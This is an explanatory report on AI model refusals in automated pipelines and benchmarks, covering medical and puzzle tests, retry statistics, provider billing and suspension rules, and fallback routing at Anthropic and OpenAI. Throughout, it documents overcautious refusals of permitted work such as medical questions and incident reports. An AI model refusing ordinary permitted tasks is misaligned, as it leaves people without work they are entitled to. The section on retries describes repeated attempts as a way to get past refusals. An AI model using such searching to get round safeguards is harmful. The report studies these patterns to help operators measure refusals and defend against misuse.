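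Refusals clustered in basic science on two of the datasets. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the first stage of the American medical licensing exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. On the image version of MedXpertQA, 62.5% of the refused questions were labeled "Basic Science", compared with 13.6% of the rest. Many of the refused questions described a patient but asked about a mechanism, such as the structure of an antibody or how a drug acts on a receptor. No pattern emerged on PathVQA.

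RareBench gives the model a list of a patient's symptoms and asks for ten possible diagnoses. The original prompt told Fable 5 that it was a decision support system helping a specialist. Okonkwo and colleagues thought this framing might be causing refusals, so they resent all 1,115 refused cases with a neutral prompt that only listed the symptoms. Fable 5 answered 104 of them and refused the rest. Its first diagnosis was correct in 39.4% of the answered cases, although these may have been unusually easy.

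The neutral prompt probably helped a little at most. The researchers didn't send the original prompt a second time, so some of the 104 might have got through anyway. In one group of three patients with Marfan syndrome, the model answered for two and refused for one, which suggests that small details or chance can affect whether it refuses.

Refusal rates in the re-run also varied by disease. Fable 5 still refused 99.7% of the cases in a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. It refused 48.8% in another collection, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper labels these rates as results from the original prompt, but the counts add up to the 1,011 refusals in the neutral re-run. A clinic that used Fable 5 to screen difficult cases and ignored blank results would get suggestions for some adults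 but hardly any for children with severe metabolic disorders.

Okonkwo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers every kind of use, so it would have been a poor guide for anyone planning a pipeline for rare diseases.

### Did the fallback fail?

Okonkwo and colleagues also report that Anthropic's fallback did not work. They had read in Anthropic's release documentation that flagged queries go to Claude Opus 4.8, so they expected the responses to name that model. All 1,945 refusals named Fable 5 instead.

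This doesn't show that the fallback was broken. Anthropic's API uses a fallback only if the developer requests one, by adding a `fallbacks` setting and a header that turns on the test version of the feature. One version of the header is dated 1 June 2026, so the feature was probably available when the researchers ran their tests. They describe sending a single user message with no system prompt, and don't mention a fallback setting. Without that setting, the API should return what they saw, a refusal under Fable 5's own name. Showing that the fallback was broken would require evidence that the researchers requested one and still got refusals.

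A company could easily make the same mistake. A developer who has read that refused requests go to another model might see no need to write code to handle refusals.

The paper also leaves open whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused the refusals. The researchers recorded each response's stop reason, but their list of fields doesn't include the category that Claude now returns with classifier refusals. If the category was available at the time, recording it might have answered the question.

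### When a blank counts as a wrong answer

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature, with human experts marking the answers. Of the 4,012 responses, 41 were blank, and all of them scored zero. Six of the blanks came from Claude Fable 5, which had failed three times on each of those questions. One question asked for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous".

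The records don't show what caused the six blanks. A second run used up to ten reworded versions of most questions, and its logs show that a content filter blocked all 47 of Fable 5's failed responses. The same run had 757 technical failures in which a Mistral model returned unreadable output. Both kinds of failure scored zero, so the main score doesn't distinguish a model that a filter stopped from one that malfunctioned.

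Blank answers made little difference to the ranking. When Foster and colleagues counted only the questions for which every model had returned some text, Fable 5's score rose from 72.3% to 73.5%, and the top eight places stayed the same. Missing answers were rare among the leading models, and Fable 5 was well ahead.

Refusals sharply lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on *EnigmaForge*, a set of 600 logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks (Eisner, 2026). A filter blocked the model on 585 of them. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered, where 1.00 means that it recovered every fact, but only 0.023 across all 600, with unanswered puzzles counted as zero. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal notation but answered many of those written as prose. Eisner treats the affected scores as lower bounds and says they shouldn't rank as zeros. The main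 table still sorts models by their score on all 600 puzzles, which puts Fable 5.1 last, though a separate column shows how many it answered.

*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict how a simulated environment will respond to an action, shows how refusals can create a difference between two models' scores. Claude Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%, nearly always because a filter flagged the request as harmful cyber content. On the items they answered, the two scored almost the same, 36.8% and 36.6%. If refusals are counted as failures, the published figures give scores of about 7% for Fable 5 and 22% for Fable 5.1. A reader who didn't know about the refusals would think the newer model was three times as good at the task. The two models answered different items, so the nearly equal scores aren't a perfect comparison either.

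The refusal rate varied widely by type of item. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items involving code but only 11 of 334 involving games. Compared with Fable 5, it refused about half as often on GlobeBench but nearly three times as often on EnigmaForge. A company therefore can't safely rely on a refusal rate from someone else's test and has to measure the rate on its own reports.

### How to catch the refusals

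The company should record a refusal as its own outcome, separate from labels and technical faults. The script could give each report one of four statuses: labelled, refused, failed or invalid. In the morning, the four counts should add up to 10,000. This check is crude, but it would catch a refused report that had disappeared.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flagged each refusal instead of scoring it. Refusals occurred in 4.3% of the main trials, mostly on two questions about veterinary dilemmas, and the study left those two questions out of its main comparison. It also kept the text of many flagged replies. In 118 of 121 flagged cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had discussed the moral question but declined to answer it with a number. Counting the refusals without reading them would have hidden that the required format was at least part of the problem.

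An overall refusal rate is not enough, because it can stay at 3% while a quarter of the severe reports go missing. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate for each group that a study compares. The company could count refusals by site and type of incident. If the chemical plant has a refusal rate of 20% and the head office has almost none, comparing their severity figures makes little sense.

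Someone also needs to test the refusal detector. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", but their search expected a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals with a curved one, all about North Koreans. Fixing this raised Llama's measured refusal rate for North Koreans in that dataset from 1.15 to 1.76 times its rate for Americans.

The refused reports should go to a person, preferably through an urgent queue rather than the lowest one, because five out of six of them in the example are severe. If nobody has time to read all 300, a random sample of 30 can be used to correct the statistics. Suppose 25 of the 30 turn out to be severe. The best estimate for the full 300 is then 250, which brings the overall share back to 10%. Allowing for the small sample, the true share is probably between 9.5% and 10.3%. Someone still needs to find and act on the severe reports among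 the other 270.

Sending one report per request helps. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) put 1,024 encyclopedia texts into a single request of 126,000 tokens. Two providers rejected requests of this size because of a few passages, without identifying which ones. The researchers repeatedly split the collection in half to find the passages that triggered one provider's filter, which took 105 calls. If the nightly job sent reports in groups of 50 to save money, one threatening letter could leave 49 other reports without labels.

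Another option is to use a model with no external filter for the whole job. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), which presents a set of questions about reports on wars and humanitarian crises, found that filters on some commercial APIs refused part of the material. It used an open model, run locally, to generate the questions so that the filters wouldn't decide which subjects the dataset covered. An open model can still refuse without an external filter, as Llama 3.1 did with the requests about North Koreans, and it may be less accurate than a commercial one.

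If the company sets up a fallback, it should set an alert for refusals that the fallback doesn't answer. Anthropic suggests recording one event for every refusal and another for every fallback answer, then tracking the difference between the two counts. If the main model refuses 300 reports and the fallback answers 280, the alert should cover only the other 20. An alert on all 300 would go off every night, and the staff would soon learn to ignore it.

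Anthropic doesn't offer automatic fallback for batches, and a batch item that includes the `fallbacks` setting comes back as an error. When the batch finishes, the script has to collect the refused items and send them to another model itself. It should do this before the second program reads the database and decides whom to wake.

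## Does asking again work, and what do providers do about it?

A script could resend a refused report to the same model before passing it to another. A model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request on the next try. Whether retries are worthwhile depends on how often this happens.

### The arithmetic of retries

If a model refuses a request with probability r on each independent attempt, the chance that it refuses n times in a row is rⁿ. The chance of at least one answer in n attempts is therefore 1 − rⁿ. If r is 0.8 and n is 5, this is 67%.

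Now suppose the model always refuses 80% of requests and never refuses the other 20%. Sending each request once would give the same refusal rate as before. But five attempts, or any other number, would get answers to only 20% of the requests.

Real models could fall anywhere between these two cases. For example, a model might always refuse half of the difficult requests and have a 50% chance of refusing each of the others on any attempt. After one refusal, the next attempt would have a one in six chance of working. That chance would fall to one in ten after two refusals in a row and one in eighteen after three, because each refusal makes it more likely that the request is one the model always refuses.

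An overall refusal rate can't distinguish these cases. Someone has to send the same requests several times and count the results.

### Sending the same request five times

In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) sent 1,200 different requests to four large commercial models, repeating each request five times per model. Each request asked the model to dodge a claim with a bad argument, such as attacking the person who made it. Kanke produced the requests by combining 80 claims with 15 ways of wording the request. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into word choice, was 1.0. Two other models judged the replies and agreed on whether a reply was a refusal 98.9% of the time, though no person checked their verdicts.

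GPT-5.5 was sent each request five times. It refused 48.4% of the requests every time and answered 44.1% every time. Only 7.5% got a mixture of refusals and answers. If it had refused each attempt independently at its average rate of 52.8%, about 94% of the requests would have got a mixture.

In the published figures, about 92% of GPT-5.5's refusals were of requests it refused all five times. Retrying up to four times after a refusal would therefore have produced an answer in only about 8% of cases.

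| Model | Average refusal rate | Requests refused all five times | After a refusal, chance of an answer in the other four attempts | The same chance if every attempt were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 48.4% | about 8% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 39.6% | about 16% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% | almost 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100% | almost 100% |

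DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 are the exceptions, but they refused only about twenty times in 12,000 attempts. When either model refused a request, it answered the same request on all four other attempts, so retries seem to work best with the models that refuse least often.

The 1,200 requests in DeflectBench are unusual, and they combine 80 claims with only 15 wordings. The wording affected refusal rates far more than the claim did. Average refusal rates for the claims ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%, while changing the wording around the same claims could change one model's rate by nearly 100 percentage points.

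The nightly job sends the same instruction with all 10,000 reports, so if that instruction is causing refusals, retries will mostly repeat them. The developer would do better to correct the instruction once, by saying accurately what the texts are and what the label is for.

### Retrying harmless requests

Companies mostly want to recover from false positives, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides more direct evidence on those. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests to six models. When a model refused a prompt outside the harmful set, Jordan sent the same prompt four more times. Two models from other companies judged each reply, and it counted only if they agreed.

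| Model | Refused prompts with usable verdicts | Prompts that got both refusals and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 30 (10.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 144 (11.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 9 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 75 (9.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 105 (15.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 37 (11.0%) |

These percentages are rough because the judges disagreed most about borderline replies, which are also the most likely to change between attempts. Under the loosest rule for handling disagreements, the share rises for every model, to between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan warns against using the figures to rank the models. The count leaves out prompts that a model refused at first and then answered all four times, so a retry might work a little more often than the table shows.

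Even a prompt with mixed results usually gets refused again. When Jordan sent these prompts again in a later, separate test, the models complied 23.1% of the time. At that rate, if retrying could change the result for 10% of the 300 refused incident reports, one retry each would produce about 7 labels. Three retries each would produce about 16 but take almost 900 extra requests. The rare-disease researchers got answers to a similar share of refused cases, 9%, when they sent them again with a neutral prompt.

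Jordan retried only refusals written by the model. In the first round, Anthropic's classifier stopped Claude Opus 5 on 794 prompts, and the model itself refused another 790. For classifier refusals, the best available guide is Anthropic's earlier warning that retries usually fail. A program can at least detect these refusals from the refusal signal and avoid retrying them.

### What small open models can show

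The largest of these experiments used much smaller models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds (starting points for the random choices) at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

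| Model | Five attempts at temperature 0 | Five attempts at temperature 1.0 | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Many of the label changes were between refusal and partial help, so a changed label doesn't necessarily mean that a refusal became an answer. If partial help counts as a refusal, the average share of requests with a changed label falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

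Some of the changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0 in 154 cases, but the judge gave mixed labels in 9 of them. For Llama, it did this in only 1 of 643 such cases.

The unstable requests were mostly borderline ones. In a closer look at Llama, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted requests into topics by keyword, so the groups are approximate, but the difference is very large.

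Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its tests at this setting, where the model always chooses the most likely next word. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. The computers process several requests at once, and the mix of requests slightly changes how the arithmetic is rounded. Occasionally this changes one word, which then changes the rest of the response.

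Larsen cautions that larger or closed models may behave differently. In five attempts at temperature 1.0, GPT-5.5 gave mixed results on 7.5% of Kanke's requests, a smaller share than any of the four small models on Larsen's. Claude Opus 4.7's averages imply mixed results on at least 10%, which could put it in the same range as the small models. The two studies used very different requests, so this comparison is weak evidence. The small models' results support the general pattern that most refusals repeat and a minority change, but their rates aren't a sound basis for predicting what a current commercial model will do.

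### Why a few unstable refusals matter to a provider

An honest company gains little from retries because it needs labels for most of its 300 reports, but someone trying to misuse a model may need only one answer. If a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts, which a program can make in a few minutes, have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

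In Larsen's data, the small models fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, about 13%. In the other 87%, 20 attempts produced no full compliance. For half of the 454, the expected number of attempts before the model complied was two or fewer, so the model was already complying about half the time or more on those requests. Repeated attempts mainly expose requests on which the model's training was already weak.

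A provider would like to stop this kind of searching without blocking honest retries, but the two look almost identical because in both cases the same text arrives from the same account a few seconds later. The script sending it might just have ordinary code for network faults that treats a refusal as another failure, or somebody might have written it to keep asking until it gets an answer.

Rewording a request also gives the provider little reliable information. The nightly job's developer might truthfully add that the texts are incident reports, but someone requesting malware could add the same sentence, and the provider can't easily check it. The provider also doesn't see what happens to the answer afterwards.

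OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request whose purpose is unclear, because the person asking might want to fix the weaknesses or exploit them. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions on such requests have caused friction for people working in good faith.

If the provider's systems could reliably recognise a false positive, they would have allowed the request the first time, and a retry adds no evidence about who sent it or why. Providers have therefore mostly turned to measures that respond to the amount of suspicious traffic, which also affect honest callers whose requests often look suspicious.

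### Charging for refused requests

Anthropic charges for some refusals. If the classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic bills it at the normal rate when the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`, but doesn't charge when the category is `cyber` or `general_harms` or when there is no category. If the classifier blocks a reply partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already sent, whatever the category.

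Anthropic says the billing is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale". It chose the three billed categories because it had measured few false positives in them as of September 2026. The list may change as Anthropic continues to measure false positives.

When a provider charges for refusals, a program that tries a thousand variations of a request to find one that works pays for all thousand, not just the one that worked. This should discourage people who need many attempts and have little money, but it probably won't stop someone who expects a single answer to be very valuable.

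Honest callers pay the same rate. Retrying 300 reports three times each, at 412 input tokens per request (the size of Anthropic's sample request), would add about 370,000 billed tokens to the nightly job if every refusal fell into a billed category. That is a small bill for most companies, but long documents would cost much more because the price depends on the amount of text.

Even if false positives are rare across all customers, a single customer can get many of them. A laboratory that sends thousands of harmless biology questions a day could receive a large share of the false positives in the `bio` category and would pay for each one. Anthropic notes that useful life sciences work can trigger that category.

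A developer can trigger the `reasoning_extraction` category by accident. If a "reasoning" field led the classifier to block all 10,000 of the nightly job's requests, the company would pay for 10,000 empty replies, or 40,000 if the script retried each one three times. Anthropic tells developers in this case to change the prompt, and to contact support with the request's ID if the reworded version still gets a refusal.

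Anthropic counts every refused request against the customer's rate limits, even if it doesn't charge for the request. These limits cap how much a customer can send in a given time, so a script that keeps retrying refused reports may delay others that the model would have labelled.

### Extra checks and suspended accounts

OpenAI's measures depend more on an account's recent history. OpenAI delays some requests while it runs additional safety checks. It says a request's content can trigger these checks, as can a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems flag as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks may temporarily run on every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including those about unrelated subjects.

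The checks stop once recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and a temporary period has ended. New activity that looks risky can extend the period, so a retry loop could make the checks last longer. If the nightly job kept resending 20 reports that quoted malicious code, OpenAI's systems might treat the requests as suspicious, which could slow down thousands of reports about wet floors and broken handrails.

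OpenAI says a notice about these checks doesn't by itself mean it has found a policy violation. If an allowed request is blocked, OpenAI suggests trying a narrower version with only the context the task needs. It also warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed and may not get an answer.

After enough suspicious activity, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to models that it classes as High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. Its page mentions a seven-day period and tells customers to contact support if they think the suspension is a mistake and need access back sooner. A suspension would be more serious than the 300 refusals, because seven nights without the model would leave 70,000 reports without labels. A company that only needs one-word labels could avoid this rule by using a model outside those two classes.

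OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the separate end-user identifiers described earlier, which developers send in the `safety_identifier` field. If developers do this, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole organisation.

For the incident form, the natural choice would be a separate identifier for each employee who submits a report. But some companies let staff report incidents anonymously, so there may be no person to identify. Many automated pipelines have no end users at all. For example, a program that summarises news articles overnight sends every request on behalf of the same company, so separate identifiers offer it little protection.

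In its guidance on biology and chemistry for GPT-5, OpenAI explains that all future GPT-5 requests from a blocked identifier will return an error, and that it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. If a developer used one identifier for an entire pipeline, all of the pipeline's GPT-5 requests could fail. The whole organisation can also lose its access after repeated violations.

Other providers may suspend customers in a similar way. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Alvarez (2025) reported that Azure had temporarily blocked their company's whole OpenAI service for behaviour that might violate its content policy. Alvarez thought the cause might be explicit medical terms in study material that students had uploaded, and had expected Azure to reject only the individual request. This is one customer's account and doesn't establish the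 cause, but it shows that a company that has planned only for single refusals may temporarily lose the whole service.

Even fairly accurate account-level measures can easily affect more honest customers than dishonest ones. Suppose 10,000 accounts run into repeated refusals in a week, and 100 of them are trying to cause harm. A rule that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 would suspend 90 harmful accounts and 198 honest ones. Human review should reduce these errors. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic, but accepts that they will sometimes flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

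I think the measures are still easier to defend than doing nothing, given how cheaply a program can repeat a request.

Honest callers can also partly control the burden on them, because a script that never retries a classifier refusal produces a quarter as much suspicious traffic as one that retries three times.

### Trusted access

Companies whose ordinary work keeps triggering refusals can instead apply to a provider's trusted-access programme. The provider checks who the customer is and what they plan to do, then relaxes some of its safeguards for them. Unlike a retry, this gives the provider evidence of the customer's purpose, so it doesn't have to guess from the wording of each request.

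OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI described it as a framework based on identity and trust, and customers in it still have to follow the usage policies. The programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Red covers specialist models and needs separate approval. OpenAI says approval for Daybreak Blue applies only to a particular person or service, organisation and project, model and product. An automated pipeline can therefore qualify, but the company running it can't assume that the approval covers its other projects.

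Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which offers qualifying security professionals advanced cyber capabilities and classifiers that block less. Customers outside the programme can still use Anthropic's generally available models to review code for security, find weaknesses in their own source code and sort security alerts, but the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an exploit works.

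The nightly job falls between these. Labeling the severity of a break-in report is close to sorting security alerts, which is open to everyone. Labeling a report that quotes the malicious code looks more like malware analysis. The company probably wouldn't think of itself as doing security research, and it might not qualify if it applied.

To join, organisations must also let Anthropic retain data so that it can monitor for misuse, though some with an existing exemption are excepted. Incident reports contain names, injuries and accusations, so a company might reasonably prefer a few hundred refusals to having a provider store those reports. By default the programme covers only internal use, such as security work on the organisation's own code, and a company that wants to serve outside customers has to apply separately.

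For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a programme for vetted organisations, which have to provide extra information about themselves and their plans. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher complained that the restrictions affected half of their work and that they couldn't apply as an individual. This is one person's report, but if only organisations can apply, a small laboratory where everyone pays for their own subscription may have legitimate work and no suitable account to apply with.

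The trusted access programmes described here are also limited to cybersecurity and biology, so they wouldn't help with a report that is wrongly refused because it quotes a threatening letter. In that case, the company can contact the provider's support staff. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if there is one, and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. A script can save most of this automatically whenever it detects a refusal, which is more useful than sending the same report to the model again.

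## How do AI companies pass a refused request to another of their models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built ways to send a refused request to one of their own weaker models. The nightly job needs its labels before morning, so writing to support staff about a refused report would take too long.

### Why a weaker model may answer

A provider usually sells several models, and some could help a person planning harm much more than others could. A strong model might find a new way into a company's network, while a weaker one might only repeat textbook material. The provider therefore has a reason to block more requests on the strong model, including many that are probably harmless.

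Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and category of harm, based on what the model can do. Depending on the category, a flagged request may go to a less capable model or get no answer.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be hard to get around, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless technical work. Anthropic released the model with a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 for biology and cybersecurity. The fallback also had a commercial purpose, because it let Anthropic offer Fable 5's full ability in other areas sooner.

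The fallback seems reasonable, within limits. A malicious customer gains nothing from it, because they could have sent the same request to Opus 4.8 directly, and an honest customer still gets an answer, though a weaker one than they paid for.

But the argument depends on the provider ranking its models correctly for the specific harm. A model that is weaker overall might be nearly as good at writing malware. The argument also works best for harms that need a lot of skill. Almost any model can write a threatening letter, so sending that request to a weaker one would do little to reduce the harm. And a provider can't assume the same reasoning holds for another company's model, whose abilities and safeguards it doesn't control.

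### Anthropic's fallback, step by step

The developer has to opt in to the fallback on every request. Bricken and colleagues point out that no setting turns it on for a whole account or session. Setting the `fallbacks` field to `default` lets Anthropic choose the fallback model. The developer can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order.

The API first sends the request to the model the developer asked for. It passes the request to another model only if a classifier refuses it. If Fable 5 is overloaded or the customer has reached a rate limit, the program gets the usual error. A refusal written by the model itself doesn't trigger the fallback either, so its text still ends up in the severity column.

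With the default setting, the API sends the same request to a fallback model if Anthropic recommends one for the category the classifier assigned. Otherwise the refusal stands, as it does for `reasoning_extraction`, which has no recommended fallback. Anthropic's model list doesn't include each model's default routes, so a developer has to look at the responses to see where requests went.

A developer who names the fallback models has more control, but can choose only from the fallbacks that Anthropic permits for the requested model. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page from the UK AI Security Institute, lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. If every model in the chain refuses, the program receives the last model's refusal.

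Anthropic also remembers which model answered, a feature it calls sticky routing. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model if they include the `fallbacks` setting. The first model would probably decline these requests too, because the refused message is still part of the conversation. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash (a short code computed from the text) and not the messages themselves. The routing doesn't always work, so a program has to be ready for the first model to run again at any time.

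Sticky routing shouldn't affect the nightly job much, because the job starts a new conversation for each report. It matters more for an agent that investigates a break-in over 50 steps. If a classifier declines one suspicious file at step 10, Opus 4.8 may do the rest of the investigation, including steps that no classifier would have stopped.

### One report, field by field

Suppose the script names Opus 4.8 as the fallback and sends Fable 5 a report that quotes malicious code. The classifier declines the request before Fable 5 writes anything, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The table is based on Anthropic's sample of such a response.

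| Field | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | `claude-opus-4-8` | The model that wrote the answer |
| First item in `content` | A `fallback` block: from Fable 5, to Opus 4.8, category `cyber` | The switch and the reason for it |
| Second item in `content` | Text | The answer |
| `stop_reason` | `end_turn` | The answer ended normally |
| `stop_details` | Null | No refusal in the final result |
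| First entry in `usage.iterations` | `message`, Fable 5, 535 input tokens, no output | The attempt that the classifier stopped |
| Second entry in `usage.iterations` | `fallback_message`, Opus 4.8, 412 input tokens, 264 output tokens | The attempt that produced the answer |

The stop reason is no longer `refusal`, so a script that counts refusals by checking that field would count this report as a success. The same check works correctly when there is no fallback. If Opus 4.8 answered all 300 reports that Fable 5 refused, the script would count zero refusals.

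To find these cases, the script should look for a `fallback_message` entry in `usage.iterations` and check that the stop reason isn't `refusal`. It needs both checks because the last model in a chain gets a `fallback_message` entry even if it refuses too. Looking only for the `fallback` block would miss requests that sticky routing sends straight to Opus 4.8, because the block marks a switch after a model declines, and no model declined those requests.

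A less careful script might always read the first item in `content`, which would be the `fallback` block and contain no answer text. The developer could then add a fallback to fill in missing labels and end up with 300 blanks.

The script should also save the `model` field next to each label. In the example, Fable 5 refused 250 of the 1,000 severe reports, so Opus 4.8 would label a quarter of those but fewer than 1% of the others. If Opus 4.8 tends to choose "high" where Fable 5 would choose "critical", the difference mostly affects the reports that ought to wake someone. Someone could check for this by having both models label the same sample of reports that neither refuses.

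If the response is streamed and the classifier declines before any output, the first words arrive late because the second model has to start. If it declines partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already sent. A summary could begin with Fable 5's "An employee found a program on the laptop that" and end with Opus 4.8's account of what the program did. The script can keep the opening words when this happens, but it should discard them after a refusal without a fallback.

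Without streaming, the API drops Fable 5's unfinished text and Opus 4.8 starts again. Two scripts that differ only in whether they stream could therefore send the same report and get one summary written by both models and another written by Opus 4.8 alone.

### Where the fallback doesn't apply

Besides batches, the fallback is unavailable for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, and on some cloud platforms that sell Claude. For these, Anthropic offers code that runs on the customer's side, detects the refusal and sends the request to the next model on a list. Developers can also write the retry code themselves.

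In an agent, one model often calls others, and the developer has to add the `fallbacks` setting to each call. Suppose an agent investigating a break-in uses a tool that makes its own call to Claude to summarise a suspicious file. The tool's call doesn't inherit the setting from the agent's request. If a classifier declines the summary, the tool gets a refusal, and the agent may conclude that the file was empty.

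Bricken and colleagues explain that only the agent that received the refusal switches to the fallback model, while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. This keeps the stronger model on most of the work, but the final report may combine findings from two models without showing which model produced each one.

The fallback model has its own rate limits, and the API skips it once the customer reaches them. Suppose the script sends 200 reports a minute and the customer's limit for Opus 4.8 is 20 requests a minute. At a refusal rate of 3%, Opus 4.8 receives six reports a minute. If a chemical leak fills the queue with alarming reports and the refusal rate rises to 25%, 50 reports a minute would need the fallback, and about 30 of them would come back as refusals. The `recommended_model` field in those responses names a model to try directly, so the script could save the reports and send them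 to that model a few minutes later.

Adding a fallback model can break requests that no classifier would have declined, because each request generally has to be valid for every model on the list. If the script uses a feature that Fable 5 supports and the fallback doesn't, the API usually rejects the request before either model runs. A developer who adds a fallback should therefore test it with ordinary reports as well as alarming ones.

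### Codex in February 2026

OpenAI's reasoning for rerouting requests in Codex, its programming agent, resembled Anthropic's, but customers didn't opt in. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability. Automated classifiers checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity.

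When OpenAI wrote the page, only the newest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message about the switch. OpenAI expected to add messages to its other Codex programs within days.

In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user reported that Codex had worked normally in the morning, then became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs, which hardly anyone would have checked, and found a response from 12 February that named a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. The user later wrote that the switch had happened again even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

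A few days later, OpenAI's programmers made Codex warn users about the switch. *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026) describes code, dated 16 February, that compares the model the user requested with the model the server reports. If they differ, Codex shows one warning for that turn, with a link to the identity check. Software controlling Codex through its interface received the warning as an ordinary text message beginning with "Warning:".

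A person can easily understand that message, but a program would have had to search it for the word. Another code change, *Feat*, added a notification called `model/rerouted` with the reason `highRiskCyberActivity`. Software could then detect the switch without interpreting text, and could stop a job instead of accepting code from a model nobody had chosen.

OpenAI's account of the system does not include the number of users rerouted by mistake. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that they might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It asked users to report mistakes through the `/feedback` command.

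The phrase about traffic can't be converted into a number of users. It was an expectation, not a measurement, and it covered both correct and mistaken switches. It also referred to traffic, while OpenAI was applying checks to whole accounts. If the system rerouted 5,000 out of a million requests (0.5%), those could come from 5,000 people with one rerouted request each or from 50 people with 100 each.

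Users' reports don't settle the matter either. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant complained of "false triggers" that locked people out. In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, a commenter said that a bug had wrongly flagged some users, without saying how many, and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. These accounts make it likely that the system rerouted some people by mistake, but people who didn't notice they had the wrong model wouldn't have complained.

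OpenAI said it planned to move from checks on accounts to checks on individual requests in most cases. A false positive on one task would then no longer send a developer's other work to GPT-5.2.

### An optional retry for GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the user choose whether to switch models. When its systems flagged a request in Codex, the user saw a notice that an additional safety check was running and might take some time. OpenAI said in its first description of the system that the notice might also offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't go through this check.

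OpenAI promised that Codex wouldn't use this control to switch models silently. A user who did nothing would wait and then get either GPT-5.6's answer or the message "This content can't be shown".

OpenAI's offer to switch to Luna differs slightly from Anthropic's fallback because it appeared while the check was still running, when the original request might still have succeeded. Someone with a difficult problem could wait, but someone in a hurry might choose Luna to save a minute even though the stronger model would have answered. OpenAI also warned that changing models didn't change which requests its policies allowed.

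OpenAI described the retry as an option in its products, which suits a person looking at a screen. For API requests, it said only that they might take longer during a check. A developer could write a script that resends slow requests to Luna, but would have to decide how long to wait and would risk abandoning many good answers.

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI's version of the same article still described the additional check but no longer mentioned retrying with a faster model. OpenAI may have withdrawn the option, or it may only have shortened the article.

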